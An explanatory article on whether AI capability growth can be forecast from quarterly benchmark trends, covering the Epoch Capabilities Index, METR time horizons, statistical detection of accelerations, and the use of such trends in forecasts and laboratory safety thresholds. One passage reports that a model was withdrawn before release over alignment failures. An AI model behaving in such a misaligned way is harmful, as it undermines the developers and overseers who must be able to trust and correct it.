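# Can the growth of machine intelligence be predicted from quarterly trends?

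## What would it mean to predict machine intelligence from one quarter to the next?

Predicting machine intelligence from quarterly trends means using the test results of artificial intelligence (AI) systems over a few recent months to estimate how capable the best systems will be some months later. "Intelligence" here means measured performance across many kinds of tasks and does not imply understanding or consciousness. A system can also score highly and still fail at work the tests don't cover.

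### Narrow AI and general-purpose systems

For most of the field's history, researchers built narrow AI systems, which are designed for one kind of task with a fixed measure of success. A chess program's rating is based on its wins, draws and losses, and an image classifier's error rate is the share of photographs it sorts wrongly. The task stays the same from year to year, so the results of two programs built a decade apart are roughly comparable.

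A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not plan for. For example, the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can each write code, translate contracts and answer questions about chemistry. Such a system does not come with a single rating, so anyone who wants to rate it has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

Researchers usually measure machine intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that they give to one model after another. A benchmark can separate better models from worse ones only while the models still get a fair part of it wrong. Once the best models score 97 or 98 out of 100, the remaining errors may be due as much to faulty questions as to weak models, and the benchmark is said to be saturated. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off even if the models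 keep improving.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. It also warns of contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data and the model can answer them by recall. Forecasters therefore have to link results from successive sets of tests to follow a trend in general capability. Two measures are meant to make that trend continuous. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs.

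The frontier is the highest capability measured by a given date, counting only released models unless stated otherwise. It never falls, because a weaker model doesn't lower the best result so far. It rises when a laboratory releases a stronger model, so its level in a given quarter depends on release dates as well as on research.

### Three claims in one question

A forecast from a quarterly trend depends on three assumptions: that the recent rate of progress will continue, that a change in that rate would show up within a few months, and that higher test scores mean greater general ability. Each can be true while the others are false. A precise test might reveal a slowdown within weeks, so the second assumption would hold but not the first. Scores on programming tasks might rise steadily for years but indicate little about ability in nursing or diplomacy. Or a set of tests might track general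 ability, but with error margins so wide that a change of pace takes two years to detect.

Whether a rate persists depends on what drives it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It reasoned that spending on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can grow faster than a laboratory's total computing budget only while it is a small part of that budget. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, supports a different expectation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months, although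 it had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the work. The disagreement is about the causes of the fast growth, and a longer series of scores would not by itself show which causes will last.

A total can grow faster even when none of its parts does, so correct figures can still mislead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and, at an annual rate, 8 times in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the combined rate would have risen even if both companies had kept the same pace, because Anthropic's share of the total was growing. Revenue is not capability, but frontier capability can also start to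 grow faster in this way when a laboratory that is improving quickly overtakes one that is improving more slowly.

A model can set a record on one measure of general ability and barely improve on another from the same test. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, the highest to that date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone who needs a system that usually succeeds would therefore have seen little or no progress. The tasks also come from programming and AI research, where answers are comparatively easy to check.

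### Noise, jump and acceleration

A new reading well above the trend may be noise, meaning that the measurement is off and capability is still on trend. Noise can come from too few test tasks, from luck, or from a change in the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and attempts during a test. The reading may instead reflect a jump, a one-off rise well above the trend, after which growth may continue at the old rate. Or it may be the start of an acceleration, a lasting increase in the rate of growth.

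An invented series shows the difference. Suppose an index of capability rises by 4 points a quarter, and any single reading can be off by up to 4 points in either direction. The first four readings are 100, 104, 108 and 112. Extending the trend gives 116 for the fifth quarter, but the reading is 120. The table shows three ways the series could continue. For simplicity, only the fifth reading in the noise row contains an error.

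| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 120 | 124 | 128 |
| Jump | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 124 | 128 | 132 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 128 | 136 | 144 |

In the fifth quarter the rows are identical. The index has gained 8 points where it used to gain 4, so an analyst who looked only at the latest change would conclude that progress had doubled in all three cases. The rows differ in the sixth quarter, with gains of 0, 4 and 8 points, but a reading that can be off by up to 4 points may not show which case is true. A sixth reading of 124 fits all three, since the true value could be 120 with an error upwards, 124 with no error, or 128 with an error downwards.

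By the eighth quarter, the acceleration is clear. The true value is 144, and even an unlucky reading of 140 is above 136, the highest reading a jump could produce. The true value is now 16 points above the old trend, a full year's progress at the old rate. Noise and a jump are harder to tell apart because the distance between them stays at 4 points, so an eighth-quarter reading of 130 fits both. The analyst can average several quarters or, more quickly, retest the fifth quarter's model, since an error from luck will tend to shrink on a second run while a real gain will remain.

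Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, the model scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through its predecessors, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate of roughly 13.6 points a year. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error. That result does not show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of faster growth, because Opus 4.7 was the weaker model and did not advance the frontier.

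The fuller answer came in November, when METR, which had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, estimated that the AECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That favours acceleration, but Infobae notes METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the judgement. Reaching even this qualified answer took about seven months and access to unreleased models.

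### Who reads the trends, and for what

According to The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is tapering off or speeding up. Others have built the pace of progress into their forecasts, safety rules or public policy.

The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of their reasons was that they now estimated that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. The group also said that coding progress over the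 preceding three to five months had been faster than it expected.

In August the same forecasters changed their predictions little. METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also estimated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times, though even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. They name METR's report as the biggest single influence on the revision, so the revision depends heavily on whether one measurement, much of which outsiders cannot inspect, reflects a lasting change.

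Laboratories also track the pace of progress because some of their safety measures depend on it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate, and if the automation of AI research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The baseline includes both the rate that the company would expect and the fastest rate that it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the effective gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. At this level, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, search the logs for signs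 of danger, and submit its risk reports to an outside reviewer, among other measures.

A rule of this kind requires a distinction that is hard to make in the invented series, because the pace doubles in the fifth quarter in every row. Experts can also disagree about a real case. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. By November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reads the published report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

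Governments have the least direct view of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's findings that outsiders and policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the laboratories (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Public bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do some testing of their own. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extend it. The annual International AI Safety Report has already needed an early update because the field was moving too fast for its schedule, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

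### Is it one quantity?

All these readers would like a single number, and there is a practical reason to have one. In explaining why its model now displays the ECI by default, the AI Futures Project points out that nobody can say a new model reaches the same capability with less computing power until some measure defines "the same capability". People disagree about whether one number describes anything real. An index assumes that abilities rise together closely enough for one score to represent them, and the evidence from actual work is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents, working without help, succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average of those three rates would rise even if the agents improved only at monitoring.

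## How can general capability be put on one scale?

Putting models on a common scale requires an estimate of how hard each test is. A simple average of benchmark scores can compare two models only if both were evaluated on the same tests, and most pairs of models were not. It also treats a point gained on an easy test as equal to a point gained on a hard one. Epoch AI estimates difficulty for the ECI from the test results themselves, while METR estimates it for the time horizon from how long skilled people need for each task.

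### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score depends on the gap between the two:

score = σ(α(C − D))

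Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how fast the score rises as C passes D. If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, its slope is steep, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

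Ho and colleagues estimate the capability (C) of three OpenAI models at 1.60 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 2.09 for GPT-4.5, and 2.65 for GPT-5 in its "high" setting. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the gap C − D for GPT-4 is −0.9. Multiplying by 4 gives −3.6, which the logistic function converts to a score of about 3%. The same calculation gives GPT-4.5 about 16% and GPT-5 about 65%.

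The two steps in capability are nearly equal, 0.49 and 0.56, but the first raises the score by less than 15 percentage points and the second by almost 50. Someone who followed only this benchmark would see a sudden leap. Another step of 0.56 would bring the score to about 94%, leaving at most 6 points to gain, so progress would then appear to stall. On a benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 1, the three models would score about 29%, 40% and 54%, and progress would look steady.

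Real benchmarks differ in this way too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two have the same estimated difficulty, but going from a score of 20% to 80% requires a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method relies on models that took more than one test to link the tests to each other. Suppose every slope is 1 and a model scores 82% on an easy test and 18% on a hard one. Its capability is then about 1.5 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.5 units below the hard test's, so the tests are about 3 units apart. If a weaker model scores 50% on the easy test and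 a stronger one scores 50% on the hard test, those two models are also about 3 units apart, even though they have no test in common.

With more than a thousand scores, such links never agree exactly, so the researchers looked for the values that fit best overall. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared errors between predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to connect the tests. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so nothing in it forces capability to rise over time. Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model.

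The formula doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is halved and every slope is doubled. The researchers therefore had to set the scale by convention, and gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

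Ratios between scores are meaningless as a result. On the paper's scale, GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's. Stretching and shifting the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81 in its June 2024 version) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 puts GPT-4 at 125, which makes GPT-5's score only 20% higher. Ratios between gaps don't change, so the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 1.14 times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 on both scales.

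The formula, which describes each model's capability with one number, explains on average 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite tendency. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

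Epoch AI also publishes indices for single fields such as mathematics and software. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. A model that scores 155 overall can therefore score 160 in mathematics, which means that it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

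The general score depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also checked whether AI companies inflate the results by training for well-known tests. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results the companies publish than on others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

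### The time horizon

METR's scale has a natural unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. A person takes about three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to greatly speed up a program that simulates past financial trades.

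The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then had each AI model attempt every task about eight times and counted each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a model had to match a human standard to succeed.

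For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is 0 and the probability is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

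A model with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 65% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizons of real models were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. A lower β flattens the curve and widens this gap, which is almost elevenfold for Claude Opus 4.5.

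METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses the same procedure. Both horizons come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon can fall when a model improves at long tasks it usually fails, because the added successes flatten the whole curve. Claude Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon may therefore partly reflect the curve's shape, and not only unreliable work on short tasks.

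*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks. But the time depends on who does the work. When METR tested issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So a "one-hour task" is one that takes an hour for a skilled person who is new to the project.

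A task that is quick for people can also be hard for a machine. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of visual puzzles that a person can often solve in a few minutes but that models of the time almost never solved. METR's tasks included no such puzzles, and a suite that included them would have given shorter horizons.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption by estimating the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and that outside this range it rises roughly with the logarithm of time. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress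 from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Their curve also predicted results left out of the fit better than the straight-line version did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over the years, but their finding changes how to interpret a given increase. This matters most for older models such as GPT-4, whose horizon of about 4 minutes is inside the flat stretch.

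### Converting one scale into the other

Some models have both a capability estimate and a time horizon. Ho and colleagues took a random 60% of these models and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They used the other 40% to check the result. With the horizon in minutes, the line corresponds to this formula:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

OpenAI's o3, for example, has an estimated capability of 2.51. The formula gives it a horizon of about 108 minutes, and METR measured about 110. However, o3 may have been among the models used to fit the formula. The table applies the formula to the three models from the worked example.

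| Model | Capability, C | Score on the imaginary benchmark | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 16% | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 65% | 3 hours |

Every increase of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon, wherever on the scale the model starts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a similar figure for the public index, the ECI, on which a doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points at launch.

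The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks usually do worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data for the comparison. A score that combines many tests is therefore a better guide to performance on METR's tasks than most individual tests are.

The formula assumes that the same straight line holds for every model at every level of capability, but a model trained mainly for programming could have a much longer horizon than its general capability implies. The conversion also magnifies errors, since overestimating C by 0.1 lengthens the predicted horizon by about 45%. Any two quantities that rose steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated, so a high R² across several years of models does not establish that the ECI and the time horizon move together from one quarter to the next.

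### Separate scales for separate abilities

Both measures reduce a model's capability to one number. A model's ECI score also depends on which other models and tests are in the data, because Epoch AI fits all the results together. New results can therefore slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it.

The ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) framework scores models on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Its developers described each level of demand, from 0 to 5 and above. In spatial reasoning, for instance, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, and picturing where a ball will land in a mild wind is level 3. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and the developers checked a subset of the ratings against human judgement.

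To score a model on one dimension, the developers select the questions that demand at least as much of that dimension as of any other. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level, and the score is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The levels come from written descriptions and do not depend on how other models perform, so adding a model does not change the other models' scores. Scores also have a concrete meaning, since in most fields of knowledge level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

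Researchers have published such profiles for 21 language models, none of them Claude models. The questions are text only, and the models could not use tools. No question has a rating above 5, so the strongest models' scores depend on questions well within their reach. The method also works poorly when a model's abilities are uneven. For example, a question may require level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology. If a model fails it because its biology is too weak, the failure lowers its mathematics score but not its biology score.

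One dimension, Volume, is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete a task. The frontier on this dimension has risen in nearly a straight line, which agrees with the exponential growth of METR's time horizons. Most of the other dimensions have also risen in nearly straight lines, but their levels are defined by written descriptions, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

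### Does capability have a natural vertical axis?

It is unclear how much progress a step on either the ECI or the time horizon scale represents. Epoch AI describes the rise of the ECI frontier since September 2024 as linear, while a chart of time horizons in minutes curves steeply upwards over the same period. The conversion formula shows that both charts may depict the same progress on different vertical axes.

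Choosing between them would require a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in capability, as they do for temperature on a good thermometer. Nobody has such a scale for AI. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on how the scale was built.

The distances between models on the ECI depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well. On the imaginary benchmark alone, the straight line would make the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 more than three times as large as the step before it, whereas the logistic curve would make the two steps nearly equal. The disagreement should be smaller in the real data, because most models also have scores in the middle range of some benchmark, where the logistic curve is almost straight.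 But the formula assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. If the shapes differ, the scores may still put the models in the right order without determining the distances between them.

Minutes are an odd unit of capability, even though they have a true zero and a fixed size. In the table, GPT-5's horizon is 158 minutes longer than GPT-4.5's, which is 23 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this one step would be almost seven times as large as all earlier progress in AI. Minutes don't seem to measure people's abilities well either. METR's maintainers finished their tasks 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, but few would conclude that they were 5 to 18 times as capable. The time people need plausibly grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. If so, the steep curve mainly reflects how long hard tasks take people, and the logarithm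 of the horizon is the better guide to capability.

The tests also change as models improve, because benchmark designers look for tasks that are hard but not impossible for current models. Many recent benchmarks involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the newest models. Adding these benchmarks to an index can make those models gain more on the index than they do in general. METR's tasks come from similar fields, so the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two relied on unrelated evidence.

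Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. It also says that a change in the slope of the trend indicates a change in the pace of progress. The objection weakens this second claim over long periods, because a gradual bend could come from the scale. The claim is stronger over short periods, because a smooth change of scale is nearly a straight line over a short stretch. A quarter with three times the usual gain will therefore stand out on both the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon.

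That argument does not hold for charts in plain minutes, because a horizon that doubles every few months gains more minutes each time even at a constant rate of growth. It also fails where a scale bends sharply. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, tasks between 3 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty, but on a logarithmic chart a model that progressed from 3 minutes to 30 appears to have made a large advance.

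The objection doesn't affect the order of the models, except where two models are close and have different strengths. Nor does it affect forecasts that a test can settle, such as a prediction that a model will complete half of METR's eight-hour tasks by a certain date. An ECI forecast can also be put in this form, because Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. The objection does undermine claims that AI has become twice as capable or that its intelligence is growing exponentially, because such claims can be true on one axis and false on another.

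## How much can one quarter of data show?

Most changes of pace that people argue about are much smaller than a tripling within one quarter. Whether a few readings can reveal them depends on how large the errors are and how long a period the readings cover.

### How error affects a slope

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 3.75 points a quarter. To find out whether the pace has changed since, an analyst could take one reading a quarter and fit a straight line that minimizes the squared errors. If every reading has an independent error with standard deviation s, the slope of a line through n readings has this standard error:

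standard error = s√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

The formula divides s by the square root of the sum of the squared distances between each reading date and the average date. For evenly spaced readings, that sum is n(n² − 1)/12. With two readings, the slope is the difference between them, and the formula gives s√2.

Two points is a reasonable illustrative value for s. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3.2 points on either side of its score. That corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 2. The table below shows what this implies for the slope. Its last column shows how many times the old pace the new pace must be for the expected slope to exceed 3.75 by 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

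| Readings | Time covered | Standard error (points a quarter) | Pace that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2.8 | 2.48 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 1.4 | 1.74 times |
| 4 | 9 months | 0.9 | 1.47 times |
| 5 | 12 months | 0.6 | 1.33 times |
| 6 | 15 months | 0.5 | 1.25 times |

One quarter provides two readings, one at each end. If the pace doubles, the expected gain over the quarter rises by 3.75 points, which is only 1.3 times the standard error, so the analyst would probably miss the change. The chance of detecting it is about 75% with three readings and close to 99% with four. If the pace rises by only 30%, the expected gain rises by 1.1 points a quarter. The analyst would need about six readings to detect that change and would still miss it about a third of the time.

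Measuring more often within the quarter has limited benefit. Four monthly readings would lower the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.7, and fourteen weekly readings would lower it to 1.7. Over such a short period, trends with slightly different slopes produce nearly the same readings.

An analyst could also skip the significance test and announce a doubling whenever the index gains at least 7.5 points in a quarter. The analyst would then detect a real doubling in its first quarter only half the time, and would announce a false one in about one out of eleven ordinary quarters.

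These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the old pace as known exactly. Ho and colleagues estimated frontier growth at 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the old pace is uncertain by about a fifth. If the analyst had estimated it from only four quarterly readings, the standard error would be 0.9 points. A pace 1.3 times the old one would then stay below the threshold however long the new series became.

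The calculation also assumes that capability follows a straight line, apart from measurement error. A jump halfway through a short series changes the slope of the fitted line even if growth is equally fast before and after it. METR estimates from about a year of data that the AECI has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Five quarterly readings in the example would give a narrower interval of about 1.6 to 2.2, which suggests how much such complications can matter.

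### Seven real quarters

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the ECI lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. That rate is about two new records a quarter. Epoch AI's September table lists 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, ten of them set by OpenAI models. The next table groups these records by calendar quarter.

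| Quarter | Leading model at the end | Gain in the frontier (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | o1 | 6.0 |
| Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 2.9 |
| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.5 |
| Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.1 |
| Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.5 |
| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.9 |

The average gain is 3.7 points, almost exactly the long-run pace. But multiplying a single quarter's gain by four gives 24 points a year at the end of 2024 and 8 points a year three months later. Extrapolating from either quarter would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next one.

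Some of the variation comes from where quarters begin and end. Epoch AI dates the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 31, 2025. Had Google released it a day later, the gain would have been zero in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.8 points in the second.

A model can also drop out of the series. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures. A chart of released models therefore shows no improvement in OpenAI's flagship until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and then a single jump, whatever the pace of research in between. This is one reason METR's access to unreleased models was valuable.

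The gains in the table have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, half the 2.8 points the formula predicts from independent errors of 2 points. Seven quarters are too few to be sure, but neighbouring models probably share part of their error because they take many of the same tests. If so, an analyst can compare two consecutive records more precisely than the intervals suggest. Over longer periods, though, shared errors can distort the trend. If the newest benchmarks make all the newest models look too strong, the end of the trend line is too high, and adding more models tested on the same benchmarks does not correct it.

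The newest scores are the least certain. Epoch AI treats the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as free of error, so every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval about 2 points wide. Claude Fable 5, which scores more than 12 points above GPT-5, has an interval over 6 points wide.

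A record is the highest score available, and a high score is more likely than a low one to contain an upward error. The top four models in the September table, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, score within 1.5 points of each other. If three equally capable models each have an independent error of 2 points, the best score among them is on average 1.7 points too high. This bias raises every reading by a similar amount as long as the number of close competitors stays the same. If more companies catch up with the leader, the bias grows and the frontier appears to rise slightly faster than it does.

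### Detecting an acceleration in simulated data

Researchers cannot use real data to measure how well a method detects accelerations, because nobody knows for certain when one occurred. Ho and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated data that included an acceleration. In a typical test, they simulated 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. The models' capability also rose steadily until the start of 2027, then rose two, four or eight times as fast.

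The researchers gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped the very high and very low scores. From the remaining scores they estimated capability with the same kind of fit they use for real models. They then fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier models and used the program to set where the lines met. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set threshold.

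With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

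Two to three months is much shorter than the six months or more in the quarterly example. One reason is that the invented data were good, with about 15 models a quarter and a typical error of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 points on the public index. The other reason is that the method has no significance test, so it can react to a steep stretch that is due to chance.

That speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on data with no acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose an analyst monitors 100 periods, 10 of which contain a real acceleration, and the method catches all 10. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. The researchers therefore recommend using the method alongside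 other evidence, to flag periods that deserve a closer look.

On the real scores, the method found a break in the spring of 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold. The simulation does not test how the method would perform if the pace increased gradually, because it uses a single breakpoint. Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes that real accelerations might be more continuous. Gradual change is harder to detect early because the first months differ little from the old trend.

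### When the tests run out

The time horizon has a larger error than the ECI at the current frontier. METR estimates the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is about 13 times the lower one, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress, or five quarters.

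GPT-5.2, the previous leader, had come out two months earlier with an estimated horizon half as long, which also lies inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Because both models attempted the same tasks, a direct comparison would be more precise than the interval implies. Lee is sure that the newer model is better but doubts that anyone can tell by how much. The apparent acceleration in METR's chart could therefore be real or a statistical artefact.

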